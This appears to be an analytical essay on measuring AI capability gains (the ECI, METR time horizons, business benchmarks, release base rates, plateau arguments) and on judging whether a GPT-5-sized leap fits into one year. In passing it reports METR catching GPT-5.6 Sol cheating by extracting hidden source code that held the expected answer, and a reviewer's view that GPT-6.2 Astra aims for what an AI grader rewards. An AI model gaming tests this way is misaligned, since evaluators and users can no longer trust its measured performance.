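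Ho and colleagues suggest using the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 as a unit, since many researchers have used both models. On their original scale, which has smaller numbers than the published ECI, GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The whole jump is 1.05 points, and o3 had already covered 0.91 of them, or 87%. Anyone who compared GPT-5 with o3, OpenAI's best earlier model, instead of GPT-4 was therefore judging only the last 13% of the jump.

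### How far to trust the index

The S-shaped curve is an assumption. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores equally well. On the straight line, going from 90% to 95% takes the same added capability as going from 50% to 55%, whereas on the S-curve it takes more. The data therefore don't settle how much capability a gain near the top of a test represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum post, makes a more general objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, and concludes that modelling assumptions determine the intervals. This objection is strongest against fine comparisons, such as a claim that one jump was 10% larger than another, and gives no reason to doubt that GPT-5 is far above GPT-4.

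Companies may also train models to do well on popular tests. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks whose results the big developers publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a ninth of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the gap is not firm evidence of training to the tests, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

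Epoch AI's index, the ECI, leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them. It can therefore measure the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but not the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 that people wanted to compare it with.

The index is better suited to questions about pace, and Ho and colleagues tested how soon it could be used to detect a change. They simulated models whose capability rose steadily until 2027 and then twice as fast, and benchmarks whose difficulty rose at a constant rate. They gave each model noisy scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. Then they estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone, fitted two connected straight lines to the estimates for the leading models, and checked whether the later line was steeper by more than a set ratio. The method detected the doubled pace about three months after it began.

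Three months is quick enough to be useful within a calendar year, although a change that began in November would probably not be detected by New Year. But when Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Suppose the pace of progress doubles in 20 out of 100 periods and the method detects all 20. It would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80 periods, so only 40% of its alarms would be right. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. On the real scores, it found progress 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before, just under their twofold threshold.

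### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit, hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks (2025)*, METR's original paper, introduced the measure using two existing collections of software and research tasks and 66 new, shorter tasks. METR first timed people with relevant expertise as they did tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

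This is the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the ECI, with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and its odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. It succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. It succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that users can trust the model with an hour's work. The hour is how long the task takes a human, not how long the model works.

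The ECI and the time horizon agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' data, a linear fit between capability and the logarithm of the horizon explains 85% of the variation. Their formula implies that GPT-5's lead of 1.05 units over GPT-4 should multiply the horizon by about 48. This is close to the ratio of 45 from Lee's figures and about twice Epoch AI's 25.

METR can locate the 50% point only if its collection contains enough tasks that the model fails. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* criticized the collection for having only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range where the best models of 2025 were. One reply pointed out that the case for exponential growth also rests on six years of earlier results and on similar trends in other data. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14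 to 31.

Models soon outgrew the larger collection too. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee reports as 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, nearly as many as the 4.6 that Epoch AI found between GPT-4 and GPT-5. By September 2026, the chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with METR's tasks.

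The task lengths are also uncertain. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for errors in human completion times could lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 60% reduction would remove 1.3 doublings. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is several times larger, so such errors matter less there than in comparisons between successive leading models.

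Cheating also affects the measurement. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR found that the horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts, so the measurement partly reflected a decision about what counts as success.

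On 20 November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that METR added much longer tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The 16-hour limit applied to the older collection of tasks, so the new one may be able to measure a horizon of around 40 hours. But Faisal describes the new tasks' lengths as estimates, and if METR didn't time people on them, any errors in those estimates would directly affect the horizon.

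### Did the gains reach across the board?

METR's tasks are mostly software and research, so even an exact time horizon could not show that a model had improved broadly. Marcus expected large gains where developers could produce good synthetic data and small ones elsewhere. A good test of his prediction would give several generations of models the same open-ended tasks.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, did something close to that. They took 615 questions from 238 business-school cases in eighteen disciplines, such as finance, ethics and leadership. One question asks for advice on whether a hospital should promote a brilliant doctor who clashes with its collaborative culture. For each question they turned the instructor's solution into a checklist, and a language model graded the answers against it. Human annotators wrote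 and applied their own checklists to a subset of the questions as a check. Four OpenAI models answered the same questions:

| Model | Average share of checklist met | Gain in points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.9% | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 16.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.2% | 2.3 | 1.2 |

From GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, scores rose by 29.0 points on numerical questions and 20.8 on non-numerical questions, and by at least ten points in each of the twelve disciplines with fifteen or more questions. Under a stricter rule that counts only answers meeting every item on the checklist, scores rose more on the non-numerical questions, by 36.2 points compared with 30.4 on the numerical ones. This is evidence against a strong version of Marcus's expectation, in which models improve at mathematics and programming but barely improve at anything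 else.

It is weaker evidence for a leap at GPT-5 itself. Four-fifths of the gain between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 had already arrived with GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. Most of the gain still comes before GPT-5 when the scores are converted to odds. Patel and colleagues attribute the small final step to scores approaching their ceiling. But under the strict rule, which fails an answer for a single missing item, GPT-5.4 gained only 1.1 points over GPT-5, and fewer than half of its answers passed. A ceiling alone can't explain that unless many checklists contain items that even an excellent answer would omit, as some may well do.

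A later result from the same study also suggests uneven progress. Claude Fable 5, a much larger model than Anthropic's earlier public releases, scored 88.0%, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%. Patel and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's emphasis on software engineering may not have helped with business analysis. The test is limited because each model answers once, in English, without asking questions or gathering information, and the checklists don't penalize false statements outside their items.

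Epoch AI looked for breadth in benchmark scores by checking whether different tests rank models in the same order. A rank correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation across pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that does better on one kind of test tends to do better on others.

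Part of this agreement is to be expected because, as Epoch AI itself warns, the newest models score highest on almost any test when the set spans 2019 to 2025. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gains. If each new model gains 20 points in mathematics and one point in writing, the two tests rank the models identically and the correlation is a perfect 1, even though this is the lopsided progress that Marcus wanted to exclude.

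Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the same scores, which finds the few weighted combinations of tests that account for most of the differences between models. The largest component gives positive weight to a wide range of tests and accounts for about half of the variation. A weaker component, barely distinguishable from noise, distinguishes models that are good at agentic tasks such as operating a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models are the main examples, hence the name "Claudiness".

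That large general component could have either of two causes. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that a developer who raises it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities. This matters for Marcus's condition because a huge leap would be broad almost automatically if there were a single ability, but would otherwise reach only the areas a company had invested in. Areas that nobody trained for or tested could then lag without affecting the published scores.

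Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that such specialization has lasted, although the gap between the mathematics and general indices had shrunk to within one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Epoch AI's software and mathematics indices can't show whether the jump to GPT-5 was equally large in both fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 in each field, so the two models are always 20 points apart.

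The widest known differences lie outside the text-based tasks that dominate these benchmarks. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive the screen poorly. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, more than the whole distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 by Epoch AI's ratio. Performance on visual tasks may be improving just as fast from a much lower starting point. But a judge who included these tasks in "the board" could see a GPT-5-sized leap in software and still find the model a generation behind at operating an ordinary computer.

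## How often a jump of that size fits into one year

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in comparable past periods. Two obvious sources for the base rate of a GPT-5-sized leap are release dates, which show how often OpenAI has launched a model with a new whole version number, and benchmark scores, which show how much the best model has improved within any twelve months.

### The gaps between whole numbers

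| New model | Launch date | Days since the previous whole number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 248 |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | 469 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 1,020 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 877 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 392 |

Only one successor in five, GPT-2, arrived within a year of its predecessor, though GPT-6 Astra missed by just 27 days. That rate is measured from the previous launch, whereas a forecaster on 1 January 2025 wants to know whether a launch will come in the next twelve months, wherever that date falls between two models.

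The simplest way to estimate this is to assume that launches happen at a constant average rate, λ per year, regardless of how long ago the last one was. The chance of at least one launch in a year is then:

P = 1 − e^(−λ)

OpenAI launched three new whole-number versions of GPT between the launch of GPT-1 on 11 June 2018 and 1 January 2025, a period of 2,396 days, or 6.56 years. The yearly rate, λ, is therefore 3/6.56, or 0.46, and P, the chance of at least one such launch in a year, is about 37%. Extending the period to the launch of GPT-6 Astra gives five launches after GPT-1 in 3,006 days, or 8.23 years, which raises λ to 0.61 and P to about 46%. Ending the count on a launch day slightly overstates the rate. If the count runs to the end of November 2026, P is about 45%.

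Three or five launches are too few to estimate a rate precisely. Given three launches in 6.56 years, a standard 90% confidence interval for the rate is 0.12 to 1.18 per year, which puts the chance of a launch within twelve months between 12% and 69%. With five launches, the range is still 21% to 72%. Counting by calendar year suggests a chance of 50% instead of 37%, because OpenAI launched a new whole-numbered GPT model in three of the six years from 2019 to 2024.

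The estimate also depends on naming, because OpenAI decides which models get a new whole number. If it had called o1 "GPT-5" in 2024, the record to January 2025 would hold four launches, and the estimate would rise from 37% to 46% without any change in what the models could do. OpenAI could also have given GPT-6 Astra the next decimal instead of a new whole number, as it had done with the models numbered 5.1 to 5.6.

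A constant rate is a doubtful assumption because it makes a new generation as likely the week after a launch as two years later, even though these products take years to prepare. On the day GPT-4 came out, the same formula would have given GPT-5 a 40% chance of arriving before the end of 2023. Prediction markets never put that chance above 13%, and they put it between 2% and 7% in the last three months of the year. GPT-5 did not arrive in 2023, as anyone who knew how long GPT-4 had taken would have expected.

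### What forecasters expected

The first three gaps were a poor basis for predicting when GPT-5 would arrive. They roughly doubled each time, from 248 days to 469 to 1,020, and another doubling would have put GPT-5 in late 2028. One forecaster who extended the pattern in 2023 predicted the beginning of 2029, more than three years too late. Many patterns fit three gaps, and this one had no mechanism behind it. Investment in AI had also grown enormously after ChatGPT, so there was little reason to expect the delays to keep doubling.

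The prediction markets erred in the other direction. In late 2023, one market put the chance of GPT-5 coming out before 2025 at 62%, and Metaculus forecasters expected an announcement around September 2024. By January 2024, a market put the chance of release before 2025 at 76%. The constant-rate formula, applied to the record at that time, gives 42%. GPT-5 did not come out in 2024, so the formula, though cruder, did better that year. It had done much worse in 2023, and two years are too few to show which method is better in general.

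A more cautious forecast came closer. Metaculus (2023) collected predictions until 1 January 2024 in a question that paired GPT-5's announcement with possible legislation limiting language models. The median date was 22 January 2025, and half of the probability lay between 15 June 2024 and 30 August 2025. The actual date, 7 August 2025, was just inside that range but more than six months after the median.

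Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-6 to come out later than it did. In late 2025, the forecast shown beside H559's question about GPT-5 had a median release date of 6 May 2027, with a range from 11 November 2026 to 29 January 2028. Another copy of the Metaculus forecast has a median of 9 March 2027 and a range starting on 26 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, before either range began. Only 15 or 16 people had made a forecast, and if the ranges cover the middle half of the probability, as is usual on the site, they had given a date before the range about a one-in-four chance.

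The May median is also almost exactly what a simple average gives. The four gaps up to GPT-5 average 654 days, and 654 days after GPT-5's launch is 23 May 2027. Whether or not the forecasters used this average, their experience and judgment added very little to it.

None of these forecasts was about the size of the advance, so a forecaster could get the launch date exactly right with no idea whether the model would be "huge".

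### Twelve-month gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to measure the jump by score rather than by model name. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a jump of about 24 points that took 29 months.

The gain in any twelve-month period is the best score of any model released by the end of the period minus the best score from a year earlier. Moving the period through the record one day at a time gives the following gains.

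| Twelve months | Best model at the start | Best model at the end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2024 | GPT-4, 126.2 | o1, 142.7 | 16.5 |
| To 16 April 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, 127.6 | o3, 147.1 | 19.5 |
| To 7 August 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.0 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 20.0 |
| Calendar 2025 | o1, 142.7 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | 12.4 |
| To 9 June 2026 | o3, 147.1 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | 15.4 |

The largest one-year gain in this data is 20 points, or 84% of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It appears only in windows that end between 7 August and 11 September 2025. A window that ends on 12 September starts from o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, and the gain drops to 13.4 points.

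The figure is so neat because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 anchor the scale and are 20 points apart by definition. Only GPT-4's position, 3.8 points below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is estimated from the benchmarks here, and it is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the full jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could be anywhere from 20 to 29 points. If it was 20, the year to August 2025 contained a whole GPT-5-sized leap, but on the central estimate that year fell a little short.

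In the first year after GPT-4's release, the same record rose by 0.3 points, followed by 16.2 in the second year and 15.9 in the third. The first-year gain was so small because GPT-4 stayed on top for most of that year. Epoch AI found that no later model has led for as long, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted little more than three months.

Gains measured by calendar year are especially sensitive to a single release date. OpenAI released o1 on 17 December 2024. If it had done so three weeks later, the gain would have been 10.5 points for 2024 and 18.4 for 2025, making 2025 the year with the larger gain instead of 2024. OpenAI also announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Counting o3 from its announcement gives a gain of about 21 points for 2024 and 8 for 2025. But the released o3 may have differed from the version OpenAI showed in December, so its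 score may not apply to that earlier version.

An earlier edition of Epoch AI's index extends the record back to December 2021, though Epoch AI warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are highly uncertain. In that edition, the best score rose by about 10 points in 2022, mainly because of GPT-3.5, and by about 7 in 2023, because of GPT-4. If those estimates are roughly right, no calendar year from 2022 to 2025 contained a 24-point gain.

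### The newest scores

Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166. That is a gain of 16 points over GPT-5 in thirteen months, or two-thirds of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The steps between whole-number versions have therefore not been equal on the index, which is another reason not to use release dates to count leaps.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored a record 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A year before that date, the best model was GPT-5 Pro, at 150.3. The gain of about 24 points is as large as the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Taken at face value, this is the first twelve-month period since GPT-4's release with a gain that large.

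This gain should be treated with some caution, for two reasons. First, the window is favourable. One that starts on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.1, shows a gain of only 21 points. Second, the scores come from different editions of the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change in how Epoch AI estimates the scores and their uncertainty, and a revised method can change old scores as well as new ones. Ordinary updates also change scores. Claude Fable 5 had 161.0 in Epoch AI's table of mid-2026 and 162.5 in September. An error of one or two points matters little when comparing GPT-4 with GPT-5, but it could decide whether a 24-point threshold has been reached.

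A trend line depends less on where the window starts. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to June 2026 and found a rise of 14 points a year, while the line for non-reasoning models rose by 6. At 14 points a year, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes about twenty months. It takes nineteen months at 15 points a year, Epoch AI's earlier estimate for progress after April 2024, and four years at the older pace of 6 points.

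On the trend line, a typical year brings about 60% of a GPT-5-sized leap. GPT-6 Astra scored almost exactly on that line, which was at 165.3 on its launch day. By early November the line had reached 168, with a 90% prediction interval for the next record of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored at the upper edge of that interval. Bogaart and colleagues describe its score as above what the trend before Astra would have predicted. One model so far above the line could mean that progress has sped up, but it could also be a good result that later models take months to beat, as happened after GPT-4.

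The newest gains also differ by field. Lee puts Astra at 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software engineering index, 20 and 14 points above GPT-5 after thirteen months. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, at 167. A judge who combines the best model in each field will find more progress than one who considers only a single model, as Marcus's wording requires.

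### Growth in the time horizon

METR's time horizon grows exponentially, so it is natural to measure that growth in doublings. METR has changed its set of tasks more than once, and a growth rate is only meaningful when all the measurements use the same set.

On the original collection, METR found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. That is 1.7 doublings a year, which slightly more than triples the horizon. At that pace, the 4.6 doublings that Epoch AI found between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take about 32 months. Epoch AI also found that growth in the horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. That speedup would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months, and 4.6 doublings would still take 23 months.

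Growth was faster on the enlarged task collection of January 2026, where METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. At that pace, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year. The increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is also larger on these tasks, at roughly 45-fold, or 5.5 doublings, and would take sixteen months at the same pace.

The enlarged collection provides one direct measure of a twelve-month gain. In METR's January results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 12 hours. That twelvefold increase is 3.6 doublings, about two-thirds as many as separate GPT-4 from GPT-5. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, so the gain could be anywhere from 2.3 to six doublings, and six would be more than a GPT-5-sized leap.

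GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours and GPT-5's of 3 hours were measured on different collections of tasks, so part of the thirteenfold increase in thirteen months could come from the change in tasks. A proper comparison would need a score for GPT-5 on the new tasks.

The ECI and the time horizon give fairly similar estimates of the pace. At five ECI points per doubling of the time horizon, fourteen points a year would mean 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months, which is between METR's two rates. By both measures, a GPT-5-sized gain would take somewhat more than a year and less than two at the pace since 2024.

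### What a new training method can add

The fastest year on the index began a month before o1-preview came out. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined whether this was a coincidence. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a fixed date. Each curve was fitted to the early data only and tested on how well it predicted the following months, then the test was repeated with another observation added, a procedure that penalizes overfitting.

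On three of the four measures, progress had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Some curves without a break fit nearly as well, so the precise rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

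On 12 September 2024, the day o1-mini was released, Epoch AI's ECI trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and its line for other models at about 132.6. The difference of just under 5 points is an estimate of the one-off jump from switching to reasoning models. Perhaps a quarter of the 20-point gain in the year to August 2025 therefore came from that switch, and a forecaster shouldn't expect that part of the gain to recur every year.

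Another method of equal importance would be enough for a GPT-5-sized leap in one year only if it also sped up the progress that followed. If it gave the same one-off jump of about 5 points but left the pace at 14 points a year, the year's total would be about 19, short of the 24 needed. If it arrived halfway through the year and also doubled the pace from then on, the year would bring 26 points: 7 before it, 5 from the jump and 14 after it.

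It is much harder to say how often such methods appear. There is one clear case since GPT-4, and even that is hard to attribute to a single method. Epoch AI notes that, within the same few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, and models spent more computation on each answer and began to write out their reasoning. One case in three and a half years suggests roughly a one-in-four chance per year, but with a single event the true figure could easily be half or double that.

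The extra pace may not satisfy Marcus's "across the board" condition. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, and Epoch AI says that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. A second method with the same bias could raise the index by 26 points while many users notice little difference.

### AI that speeds up AI research

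Progress could also accelerate without a single big discovery if AI systems took over much of the work of developing their successors. A gain of 24 points in a year requires 1.7 times the recent pace, a far smaller speed-up than the runaway growth people usually associate with this scenario.

The speed-up depends on how much of the work AI can do. Some of it, such as writing code, can become very fast, while other parts, such as waiting for a training run to finish, may take as long as before. If AI makes half of the work ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, a project that took 100 days takes 55, and research runs 1.8 times as fast, just above the 1.7 needed. If AI does this for only a third of the work, the project takes 70 days and research runs 1.4 times as fast. Making that third instantaneous would not help much, because the other 67 days would remain. To reach 1.7, AI has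 to do the work that now takes up at least 41% of research time, however quickly it does it.

This calculation assumes that index points rise in proportion to the research done. They may not, since each point could be harder to gain than the last. But better models could also speed up the next round of research even more.

Computing power is the most obvious limit, because researchers with more ideas need more chips to test them. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Developers already had this growth while the index was rising by 14 points a year, so it supports a forecast that the index will keep rising at its recent pace more than a forecast that it will rise faster.

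The quality of the AI researcher also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks the industry is approaching automated AI research. But he found GPT-6.2 Astra very good at extremely hard problems and poor at working out what the user wanted, and he thought it tended to aim for whatever an AI grader would reward. A research assistant with those habits could run many experiments quickly and still waste much of the time it saved, because people would have to check what the experiments had tested.

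### The case for a plateau

The recent pace might also fall. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of fifteen record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Such a curve rises faster and faster up to an inflection point, then more and more slowly towards a ceiling. They placed the inflection point at 6 June 2025, which would mean growth is already slowing. Their curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

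The comparison favours the S-curve more than it should, as Ge and colleagues partly acknowledge. They minimized the squared error of the horizon, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Under their method, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts 900 times as much as a 10% error on a four-minute horizon. A handful of models from 2025 therefore determine most of the result, and almost any curve is close to a straight line over a few months.

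This simple S-curve is almost certainly wrong, judging by a later model. Such a curve reaches exactly half of its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks, so the ceiling should be about four hours. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, four days before the date on the preprint, and even the lower end of METR's interval for it, 5 hours, was above that ceiling. METR measured Opus 4.6 on the enlarged collection, where horizons can be somewhat longer, but GPT-5's horizon was only about 3 hours there.

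Ge and colleagues' main argument is more robust. They propose that a model's horizon is the base model's ability multiplied by the boost from reasoning, and that each follows its own S-curve. If the base model's ability doubles in a year and the boost from reasoning triples, the horizon grows sixfold, but once the base model stops improving, the horizon grows only threefold a year. Growth can look exponential for years if a new technology takes off whenever an old one levels off, but the horizon levels off after the last one does. They estimate that base models passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026, after which exponential growth would end without another breakthrough.

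The results since June 2026 do not look like a slowdown. GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's trend in September, Claude Fable 5.2 was above it in November, and METR described capabilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly. But five months is a short time, and growth slows only gradually at first after an inflection point. The ECI also rises roughly with the logarithm of the horizon, so the two need not start to slow at the same time.

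The two-part model is also hard to test for a deeper reason. If growth continues, its defenders can say that a new breakthrough must have occurred, perhaps one that the companies have not announced. The claim is testable only if someone states in advance what counts as a breakthrough. Ge and colleagues present their curves to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not as a firm forecast of their own. They are persuasive about that fragility, because the record since 2019 includes at least one change of method, and anyone who extends it assumes that more such changes will follow.

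### Jumps in older technologies

The history of AI since GPT-4 is short, so it helps to look at other technologies. In 2020 the research group AI Impacts published a study of abrupt progress in fields from shipbuilding to explosives. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above what past progress suggested. The study measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. If ships had been getting one metre longer each year and a new ship was 31 metres longer than the last, launched a year before, it would be 30 years ahead of the trend.

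AI Impacts found ten events that were robust discontinuities, each equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. The best known of the ten is the first nuclear weapons, measured by explosive power for their weight. About a third of the trends in the study contained at least one such large jump, but on average a trend had only about one per thousand years. The rate for technology in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

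AI's recent jumps are tiny by this definition. When o1 came out, its ECI was about 8 points above the trend for non-reasoning models, which was rising by 6 points a year. That put o1 about sixteen months ahead of the trend, a large step in such a fast-moving field but far less than a century. A GPT-5-sized gain within one year would be a smaller jump still, because ECI would rise by 24 points instead of the 14 expected on the current trend, and the extra 10 points equal about eight months of progress.

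Fitting twenty months' worth of progress into one year would take only a good year in a field whose annual gains have already ranged from almost nothing to 20 points. AI Impacts' study bears on a different worry, that AI might leap decades ahead overnight. The rarity of jumps worth a century of progress is therefore no argument against a GPT-5-sized leap in one year.

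## How a community verdict is formed and measured

Marcus left it to "community consensus" to judge whether a model is a GPT-5-level leap, and at least five groups could claim to be the community. AI researchers care about the hardest tasks a model can do. Paying users care whether it does their work better than the previous model did. Forecasters follow the published scores, journalists follow the launch and the reactions to it, and investors want to know which company is ahead.

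The choice of group can decide the verdict. Suppose 70% of researchers and 30% of users call a model a huge advance, and users outnumber researchers a hundred to one. Overall support is about 30% if every person counts equally and 50% if each group does.

The groups also rely on one another's opinions. MUFG's *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a note from a large bank, presented votes by visitors to a chat website as a global ranking. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by those votes. When investors and users agree about a model, the investors may be partly repeating the users' opinion, so counting both groups would count that opinion twice.

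### Published first impressions

The earliest verdicts come from people who write about a model within hours or days of its launch, such as bloggers, programmers with large followings and testers to whom the company gave early access. Each writer chooses what to judge, which prompts to use and whether to publish, so people who were thrilled or disappointed are more likely to be heard than people who noticed little change. The company also chooses the early testers and can favour people who are likely to review the model kindly.

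Some people post about a model before they have used it. Willison, for example, wrote about GPT-6 Astra before he had access to it and passed on test results from Artificial Analysis. He was open about this, but someone tallying reactions could easily count his post as an independent opinion.

Even careful early tests tend to use very few prompts. In Andrej Karpathy's blind poll on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o won four of the five rounds. If the two models were equally good and each round were a coin toss, one or the other would win at least four rounds 37.5% of the time. More voters would not have helped much, since they would all have judged the same five pairs of answers. First impressions do have the advantage of depth, since an expert can spend a day testing a model on work they know well.

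### Surveys and forecasting polls

In a survey, researchers ask a group of people chosen in advance the same question. The group could be everyone who published at a major AI conference in the past two years. The researchers can also wait until the respondents have used the model for a month or two.

But most people on such a list will probably not reply. Suppose a survey goes to 500 researchers, 100 of them answer, and 70 of those call the new model a huge advance. If only 45% of the 400 who didn't answer agree, the true figure is 50%, not 70%. The usual margin of error, about 9 points for 100 replies, doesn't cover this gap, because it is valid only if the people who replied are a random sample.

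The answer also depends on whether the survey question compares the model with GPT-4 or with its latest predecessor. Whoever runs the survey must decide how much agreement is enough, since 55% is a majority but few people would call it a consensus.

Surveys of forecasters usually collect predictions, as the one on SWE-bench Verified scores for 2025 did. Comparing the predictions with the actual result shows how surprising it was, but not whether anyone considers it a huge advance.

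Forecasting sites count whoever chooses to answer, often a few dozen people, and let them update their answers until the question closes. They too ask for a prediction, which is easy to mistake for an opinion when the question is about what people will think. Suppose reliable polls show that 55% of researchers consider a model a huge leap. Forecasters asked whether a majority will say so in a December poll may put the chance at 95%. That number measures their confidence about the poll result, so even a forecaster who finds the model disappointing should give the same number.

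A question writer can avoid the vagueness by naming a measure. NMorrison (2023) asked Metaculus users when GPT-4 would lose first place in what is now called the Arena rating (*When will an LLM replace GPT-4 at the top of the chat.lmsys.org*). The last combined forecast from the 46 participants was 19 April 2024, and GPT-4 lost the lead on 26 March.

### How the Arena rating works

The Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project from the University of California, Berkeley, and later ran under the name LMArena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, labeled A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name can't sway it.

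A simple count of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that gives every model a strength and searches for the strengths that best reproduce all the votes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, give the formula that turns a gap of Δ rating points into the stronger model's expected share of the votes, with a tie counting as half a win:

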